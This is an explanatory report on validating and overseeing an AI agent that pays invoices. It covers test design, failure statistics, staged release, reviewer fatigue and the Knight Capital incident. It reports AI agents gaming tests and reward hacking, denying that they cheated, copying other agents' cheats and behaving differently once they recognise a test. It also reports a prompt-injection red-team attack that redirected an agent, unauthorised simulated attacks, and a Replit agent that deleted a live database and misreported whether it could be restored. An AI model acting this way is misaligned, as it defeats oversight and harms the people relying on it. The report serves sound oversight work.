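Before an agent makes any real payments, testing can give the finance director an estimate of how often it will go wrong. She needs this estimate even with a payment cap, which only limits how much a faulty agent can lose in a day. The estimate is more reliable when the tests closely resemble real work, and showing that a fault is rare takes far more tests than most people expect.

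### Testing what the agent does

A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent can get the right result through a faulty process. The invoice agent might skip looking up the order and still pay a supplier the correct amount because the invoice was right. If the invoice were forged, the same shortcut would send money to a fraudster. IMDA therefore advises companies to test the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, as well as the final output. The table adapts IMDA's list of what to test.

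| What to test | A test for the invoice agent | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | An ordinary invoice that matches its order | It pays the wrong amount |
| Following policy | An invoice with no order number | It pays instead of querying the invoice |
| Asking for approval | A bill for 5,001 euros | It splits the bill into two payments |
| Using tools correctly | A bill in Swiss francs | It enters the amount as euros |
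| Coping with faults | The ledger search fails halfway through | It assumes nobody has paid the bill and pays it twice |
| Resisting attacks | Hidden text that tells the agent to skip the order check | It skips the check |

Software can score much of this from the logs, for example by checking that the agent looked up the order before it requested the payment. Free text, such as a message to a supplier, is harder to score, and IMDA suggests using a language model or a person for it. If a model does the scoring, people should mark a sample of the same runs to find out how often the model passes something they would fail.

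Reading the steps can also expose a good score that the agent didn't earn. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, reviewed records of agents attempting 40 cybersecurity puzzles and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had "solved" a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes such behaviour easier to count by planting shortcuts in the test tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them. The manufacturer could leave a file called "expected payments" in its test system and record whether the agent opens it.

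### Realistic tests and deliberate attacks

IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors the real one as closely as possible, but warns against giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world. It describes a trial in which Google and three Singapore government bodies, including the technology agency GovTech, tested computer-use agents on possible public-sector tasks.

One job was to safety-test chatbots. The team gave the agent real examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The agent handled different languages and formats well, but it read the screen through screenshots and had trouble reproducing long responses accurately. The team would probably have missed this problem with shorter test material. The agent also worked with real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, so the team could see whether it recovered from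 slow pages and usage limits.

Another job was to help citizens apply for social assistance. The team checked whether the agent left out personal details that an application didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it was given. A pass-or-fail score would have shown the problem but not these clues to fixing it.

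The team also did some red teaming. Since the agent had to talk to other people's chatbots, the testers built a malicious one that put harmful instructions in its replies. In some runs, the agent followed these instructions and went to arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would limit this. The equivalent attack on the invoice agent would come through documents, so a red team should hide commands in scanned invoices, email footers and delivery notes.

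An attack that rarely succeeds in red teaming is still a risk, because attackers can keep trying. If a hidden command works once in 100 attempts, a fraudster who sends 300 invoices containing it has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The manufacturer should fix every weakness the red team finds and still set the agent's permissions assuming that some attack will get through.

### How many clean runs are enough?

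An agent can handle the same invoice differently on different days, so IMDA advises running each test several times, sometimes with small changes. Suppose two agents each get 90 of 100 invoices right. One always fails on the same ten, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. After five runs, the first agent has handled 90 invoices correctly every time, but the second has done so for only about 59. Repeated runs can therefore show whether an agent needs a fix for one kind of invoice or is unreliable on all of them.

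Small failure rates matter because the agent carries out so many steps. If each run has 20 independent steps, about 40 of the day's 2,000 runs will fail even if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. To average fewer than one failed run a day, each step would have to succeed more than 99.9975% of the time.

Tests of whole runs can show how close the agent is to that standard. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with *n* straight successes at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials, this limit is about 3/*n*.

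| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Faulty invoices a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 900 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

Three hundred clean trials are still compatible with 20 mishandled invoices a day. Showing that the agent will average fewer than one takes about 6,000 clean trials, or about 9,500 trials if the test plan allows one failure. The manufacturer receives 6,000 invoices in three days, so its archive holds more than enough for testing. Checking 6,000 by hand at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Comparing the agent's payments with the clerks' would be much faster, but any mistake that both made would count as a success.

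These figures hold only if the trials are independent, the test invoices resemble those the agent will receive, the agent stays the same and the scoring catches every failure. Running 300 invoices 20 times each produces 6,000 runs but provides little evidence about invoices unlike those 300. A random sample also does not represent fraudsters, who choose what they send.

Rare cases need their own tests. If 1% of invoices are in foreign currencies, a random sample of 6,000 will include about 60 of them. Even if the agent handles all 60 correctly, its failure rate on foreign-currency invoices could be close to 5%.

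### Some models cheat far more than others

The choice of model can greatly affect how often an agent cheats in tests. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers reward hacking, or passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan has published results for 20 models, measuring the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

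The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be chance, but small differences mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee safety in other respects. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. The manufacturer could use such results to shortlist models, then measure their error rates on its own invoices.

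Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

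Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. If the invoice agent shares a log with other agents, the manufacturer should test them together. Blocking a bad shortcut may not be enough while the other agents can still read about it.

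### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors. The experiment did not measure whether models would think about being tested unprompted or act on it.

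Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and others in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although a model trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

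A small experiment suggests that a newer model does react. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose the wording because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The result may also be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

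A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognised that it was being tested. Suppose the invoice agent passes all 300 trials, but it recognised 240 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 60 are evidence about real work, and with so few trials a failure rate of about 5% is still plausible. That would mean failures on nearly 100 invoices a day instead of 20. In practice, nobody knows how many trials to discount. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

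Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI's models did worse in tests than in use. An agent might pay an obviously fake invoice because it has worked out that no money will move. The manufacturer can reduce both problems by testing with real past invoices in a copy of its usual systems. It should then compare the results with how the agent handles similar live invoices, which it can do before giving the agent any power to pay.

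### Releasing the agent in stages

In shadow running, the agent processes live invoices, but its payment tool sends nothing and clerks keep paying the bills. Staged exposure begins only after shadow running. The limits and criteria in this plan are invented, but they follow from the error rate the finance director accepted, one wrong payment in 1,000.

| Stage | What the agent may pay | What clerks do | When to move on |
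|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | Pay every invoice and compare results | At most 12 wrong payments among 20,000 that it would have made alone |
| Small limits | 100 invoices a day, up to 1,000 euros each | Check every payment before the 5 p.m. release | At most four errors in 2,000 payments |
| Wider limits | 1,000 invoices a day, up to 2,500 euros each | Check a random 100 a day | At most seven errors in 4,000 checks, covering two month-ends |
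| Full authority | Up to 5,000 euros each, within the daily cap | Audit a sample | The finance director reviews her approval after six months |

If the agent paid the wrong account or skipped an approval at any stage, it would go back one stage until the engineers had found the cause.

The shadow stage takes about 11 working days and is deliberately strict. An agent that got one payment in 1,000 wrong would make 20 mistakes on average and have a 4% chance of passing. An agent with half that error rate would pass about 79% of the time. The later criteria are looser because they are meant to catch an agent that has become worse. An agent with the accepted error rate would pass each of them about 95% of the time.

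Shadow running cannot test everything, because suppliers don't react to payments that never arrive and fraudsters have no reason to probe an agent that can't pay them. The second stage exposes the agent to supplier reactions and fraud attempts while a clerk can still cancel each payment.

GovTech released AI coding assistants in a similar way. After testing them against common failures and attacks, it introduced two in October 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and red-teamed its new safeguards. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. IMDA's account gives no numerical criteria for moving between phases, so another organization could copy the order of the steps but would have to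 decide when to take each one.

### What should trigger a new validation?

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026), a paper on model risk management, argues that banks' usual methods assume a model stays the same until someone formally changes it. But an agent can change even when nobody at the bank touches it, because the vendor's model or another agent that supplies its information has changed. A bank's inventory could therefore list an agent as validated when the validated version no longer exists.

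| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the version in use | The full validation, then shadow running |
| Prompt | Someone rewrites the rule for missing order numbers | The standard automated tests; the full validation if the rule concerns limits or approvals |
| Tool | The payment tool gains a refund function | Tests of tools, approvals and attacks |
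| Data source | Supplier records move to a new system | Tests on records from the new system |
| Connected agent | The agent that reports deliveries gets a new model | Tests of the two agents together |

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose using software to detect many of these changes. It would store a hash of the approved prompt, which is a short code that changes if the text is altered, and suspend the agent if the running prompt didn't match. For the riskiest agents, it would check the prompt at every use and query the vendor's system for the model version every hour. If one agent failed validation, the software would also block every agent that relied on its output, directly or through other agents.

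In a simulation of the blocking rule with 17 agents, one failure blocks the six agents downstream of it and leaves the other ten running. This outcome follows from the rule itself, so it isn't evidence that the rule prevents losses in a real company. Under the rule, a fault in a minor agent could also stop payments that barely depend on it.

The paper also proposes measuring drift in an agent's written reasoning. Software would turn each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers and compare the average of the latest 100 runs with the average from validation. The alarm threshold has to allow for the size of both samples. In the simulation, a common shortcut that left out this adjustment raised false alarms for about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents, against a target of 5%. The corrected method separated changed agents from unchanged ones perfectly, but the data were artificial and the simulated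 changes were large. The paper acknowledges that IMDA's caution about relying on written reasoning applies here too.

Narayanan and Nagaraj want every change to an agent's standing instructions to trigger validation, while IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor refinements. An experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows why even small edits need some testing. When GPT-6 Astra was told to play chess using "your ability", it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", it used the program in none of five. Five runs are too few to show that the problem has gone, but the change is far too large to be luck. A rewording could presumably also make an agent's behaviour that much worse by accident. That supports the manufacturer's plan to run its standard automated tests even after a small rewording.

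Model updates deserve full testing even when the new version is supposed to be better. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

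Checking the version number reveals a model change only if the vendor also changes the number. The daily run of 50 fixed invoices in the manufacturer's assumption register is a weak second check. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, all 50 would still be processed correctly about 36% of the time. With 200 invoices, the chance of missing the change would fall to about 2%.

### Who should run which tests?

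Developers are best placed to run tests that must be repeated often or that require detailed knowledge of the code. They can check every tool, rerun the automated tests after each change and try known attacks. The company that makes the model also tests it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and resist prompt injection, and what they do when a search tool is broken. But OpenAI cannot know how its models will behave with the manufacturer's instructions and supplier records.

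The validator should design the tests used to decide how much authority the agent gets, and hide some test invoices from the engineers. The validator should also plant the shortcuts, test whether the agent asks for approval, and repeat a sample of the engineers' tests. People who did not build the safeguards should do the red teaming.

If the manufacturer bought the agent, it may be unable to see the prompt or the code, but it can still run tests using the user accounts and much of the data, which it controls. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had its internal agents tested in this way to find out whether they leaked information. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts across four areas of the business, using methods that did not require access to the agents' code. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas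 that were off limits, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

The manufacturer could test an invoice agent bought from a vendor in much the same way, using dummy suppliers and a bank connection that sends no money. It should ask the vendor for a test copy, full logs, notice of changes and the results of any outside evaluation. It should also ask what conditions the evaluator accepted. METR, for instance, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. If the vendor refuses to provide logs or notice of changes, the agent can still prepare payments, but a clerk should release them.

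## Can human reviewers keep up?

The manufacturer still relies on its clerks to notice mistakes, however well the agent did in testing. The clerks approve some payments in advance, check a sample of the payments the agent made alone, and step in when an automatic alert flags something odd.

| Form of review | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A mistake that is visible in the case itself | A problem that shows only across several cases |
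| Sampling afterwards | A mistake that keeps recurring | A single costly mistake outside the sample |
| Intervention on an alert | An event that someone thought to define as unusual | A fraud that looks like ordinary business |

Reviewers who approve each action separately can miss problems however careful they are. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a reviewer needs may not be in the action itself. For example, each part of a split bill can look fine on its own, so the approval screen should show the supplier's other recent bills. The paper also cites research showing that the system may carry out a different action from the one the user approved, so the payment tool should tie each approval to an exact amount and account number.

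Sampling is better at detecting a change in the error rate than at finding individual errors. If clerks check 50 of the 1,900 payments the agent makes alone each day, and 0.1% of payments are wrong, they will find about one error every 20 working days. If the error rate rose to 2%, they would find about one a day.

### Ten hours of work a day

The agent refers 100 invoices a day to clerks. Suppose a proper review takes six minutes, rather than the ten needed to process an invoice from scratch, because the agent has already found the order and the delivery note. The reviews then take ten hours a day, or five hours each for two clerks. Checking the sample of 50 adds another five hours in total.

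One clerk working an eight-hour day could spend only 4.8 minutes on each referred case, even without breaks or sampling. If a new type of invoice led the agent to refer 8% of cases instead of 5%, the reviews would take 16 hours. Approving each of the agent's 40,000 daily steps would take 111 hours, at ten seconds per step.

When clerks have more payments than they have time to review, they can delay some or review them all faster. Suppliers complain about late payments, while a hasty review usually goes unnoticed. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, but this doesn't address reviewers who are available and approve too quickly.

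In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that referring more cases to human reviewers can make a system less safe, because every harmless case uses some of the attention that a dangerous one will need later. Turan demonstrates this with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases and then gets steadily worse. The result follows from that assumption, and nobody has measured where real reviewers start to tire. The argument also suggests that a fraudster could attack the manufacturer by sending dozens of harmless invoices that need review, then a false one late in the day.

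### How often people accept wrong advice

Doubts about human review are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid blame for a bad algorithm. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

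Experiments since then support his concern, although the size of the problem varies greatly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or 7% of all assessments. The rate of abandoned correct judgments must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 include cases where it was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

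*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public at identifying aircraft. One group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the other did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A company that trains clerks only to be suspicious could therefore pay invoices more slowly and reject more valid ones.

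People seem to review better when they know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online crowdworkers who had no stake in the task. Effort matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If a clerk can approve with one click but must fill in a form to reject, the company is encouraging approval. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects.

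People who supervise agents directly let much more through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these overreaching actions, or 32% excluding a harmless call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

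The medical experts and the aircraft spotters had to give their own answers before they saw the AI's, while Yan's participants saw only a proposal to accept or refuse. This may explain the gap, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. The manufacturer could easily try the first approach by having clerks enter the amount they think is due before the screen shows the agent's figure.

### What users of coding agents approve

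The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

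Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data cannot show how many harmful actions the users noticed or missed. The most experienced users may also be those who trusted the agent from the start and kept using it.

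*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so to test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though some of the drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests.

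Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. Human testers blocked only six of the 116 that the check allowed, so adding human review after the check would have raised the number of blocked commands in this test from 937 to 943. If people and software had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic had an interest in these results because it published them to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check for most users. The testers were also working on a practice project and had little to lose, whereas an engineer might look harder at a command that could delete the company's database. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real reviewers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

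### When output doubles and review does not

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

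| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment throughout the period. The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

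The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They suggest that the company could manage with less human review, at least for a while and with AI tools checking most changes.

The flat share of reversed changes does not show that the remaining reviews worked. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the measure misses undiscovered faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Because the total number of changes grew, a flat share still means more reversals. The study also cannot separate the effect of lighter human review from that of the AI reviewers introduced at the same time.

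The result is even less reassuring for payments. Engineers can usually undo a bad change to code, and users often complain when software breaks. But a supplier that is overpaid by 800 euros may say nothing, so the manufacturer could see a low rate of reported errors even if its clerks review payments badly.

### What an override rate can hide

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take to decide. A low override rate or very quick decisions may mean reviewers are approving proposals without reading them. Both figures are easy to collect, but neither measures the quality of a review.

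If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the relationship is:

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch

An override rate of 1.2% could therefore come from an accurate agent with careful reviewers or from an inaccurate agent with careless ones. The table compares the two cases over 20 working days, or 2,000 referred invoices.

| | 1.2% wrong, all caught | 6% wrong, one in five caught |
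|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 24 | 120 |
| Rejected by clerks | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong payments approved | 0 | 96 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Response times are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. A clerk who approves an invoice in eight seconds cannot have compared it with the order and the delivery note. But a clerk who takes six minutes may not have compared them either, since most of that time may have gone to a phone call.

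IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This needs a lot of data when overrides are rare. At a true override rate of 1.2%, a careful clerk who reviews 200 invoices has a 9% chance of rejecting none.

The risk function can plant errors to measure the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. For example, it could add five faulty invoices to the clerks' queue each day for 20 days. If the clerks caught all 100, the agent's real error rate on referred invoices would be close to the 1.2% override rate. If they caught only 20, the true catch rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 4% and 9%. The override rate must exclude the planted cases.

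The clerks would spend ten extra hours on the 100 planted invoices. If each invoice also took 15 minutes to prepare, the exercise would take 35 hours, or 1,400 euros at 40 euros an hour. The payment tool would need a hidden list of the planted invoices so that it never paid one. Planting only 20 would cost a fifth as much and could still expose a serious problem. If clerks caught four of the 20, the company would know that they were missing most errors, but the catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%, a range too wide to show whether a new approval screen had helped.

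The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If clerks catch a bill for nine million euros from a stationery shop, that doesn't show they would catch a forged bill for 6,200. Like the validators, clerks should know that the company plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may make them more alert and inflate the measured catch rate, but it also makes them better reviewers. The assumption register currently lists weak evidence that clerks read what they approve, and this test would provide better evidence.

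The company could instead have a second clerk re-examine 100 approved invoices without seeing who approved them. In the worse of the two cases above, about five would be wrong. This test also takes ten hours, but it uses real errors. It works poorly when errors are rare, because the second clerk might need to check thousands of invoices to find a few.

### Tencent's design against fatigue

One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its engineers use. Its approval rules vary by type of action. It can read files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. An engineer can approve a command permanently for a project. Fetching something from the web needs approval, and connections to outside tools follow a list of what to allow, ask about or refuse. Teams can loosen the defaults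 for a prototype and tighten them for a system that holds customers' data.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Before it backs up a database, for example, it tells the engineer where it will save the copy and that the original will not change. This addresses a problem documented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine but does not show what the file contains.

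An explanation helps only if it is accurate. If the agent has misunderstood the command, or hidden instructions have misled it, its explanation may be wrong in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to win approval. The invoice agent's approval screen should therefore take key facts, such as the date a supplier's account number last changed, directly from the company's records rather than from the agent's explanation.

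Permanent approvals are the riskiest part of the design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Anthropic reports that 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had set rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by requiring new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the engineer has already allowed. For example, if an engineer has permitted downloads from a documentation site, the agent must still ask before running a download command that also writes an unexpected file.

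This should mean fewer interruptions during ordinary work and more during unusual work, provided the detector can tell the two apart. Tencent gives no figures on how many suspicious commands the detector misses or how many its engineers approve anyway, though it could measure both by planting suspicious commands as a test.

### Reviewers who forget the job

Clerks who review only the invoices an agent refers to them stop seeing ordinary ones. A clerk hired next year may never process an ordinary invoice from start to finish, and would then have little sense of what a normal bill from a given supplier looks like. IMDA warns about this loss of tradecraft and adds that it can threaten business continuity, since people may have to take over when an agent fails. He et al. cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to check its work.

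The manufacturer could have each of its five clerks process five ordinary invoices a day without seeing the agent's answers. At ten minutes per invoice, this would take a little over four hours a day in total. The manufacturer could compare the clerks' results with the agent's, so the exercise could replace some of the sampling. Planted errors would show over time whether the clerks were keeping their skills.

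Training can slow the decline too. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's collection, teaches recruiters where its agents tend to go wrong, such as when a candidate has had an unconventional career. The clerks could similarly review their agent's recent mistakes each month.

### Oversight as a performance

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can turn oversight into "a performative exercise" that satisfies the rules without controlling anything. Reviewers can oversee a system properly only if they can see what it is doing, have the expertise to judge it, and have the authority and practical capacity to act. Agents make this difficult because their behaviour keeps changing and they cannot reliably explain it.

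Incentives make the problem worse, because a company that monitors its agent closely creates a record of what it knew, which a regulator can later use against it, while a company that monitors very little can plead ignorance. The manufacturer has a similar incentive on a smaller scale. It can keep reporting that people review every large payment as long as it tracks only the override rate, but if it plants errors and learns that its clerks catch one in five, it has to act.

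The argument rests on legal analysis, not measurements of company behavior, but the approval data fit it well. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control even though most had let the assistant exceed its instructions. Reed and colleagues want technical limits on what an agent can do, access to its logs while it runs, and clear routes for raising problems, possibly including the power to suspend the agent. They do not conclude that companies should abandon human oversight.

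Defenders of human review reply that companies ask people to make too many decisions of the wrong kind. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft told US officials that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject many because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

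Cutting the number of requests is not enough by itself, though. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because some people in the rule-setting group joined later without random assignment. But the "never" rules stopped every action they covered, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

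Fewer checkpoints therefore make sense only when hard limits or automated checks cover what people no longer review. Suppose 40 of the 100 invoices that the clerks receive each day have simple paperwork faults, such as a missing order number. The agent could return these to the suppliers unpaid, and a mistake would cause a delay but no loss. The clerks could then spend ten minutes instead of six on each of the other 60, including every new supplier and every bill above 5,000 euros, and still finish in ten hours. The daily caps and the ban on editing bank details would stay in place. If the clerks did not catch a larger share of planted errors with the extra time, the company would have to lower the caps or change what the clerks see.

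## How is a running agent watched and stopped?

Clerks and payment caps limit the harm a faulty agent can do in a given time, but the harm continues until somebody notices and stops it. Several companies have discovered during an incident that nobody was responsible for watching the agent or stopping it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best record of a runaway system predates AI agents. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The loss came from a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

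In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the old code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work.

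From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many shares it had traded. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind as trading grew.

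Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Two duties were missing. Nobody had to read the emails, and nobody had instructions on when to disconnect the router.

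### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but only as an instruction to the agent. Nothing prevented the agent from reaching live data while it worked on an unfinished app. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive later said the company would automatically separate apps in development from live data.

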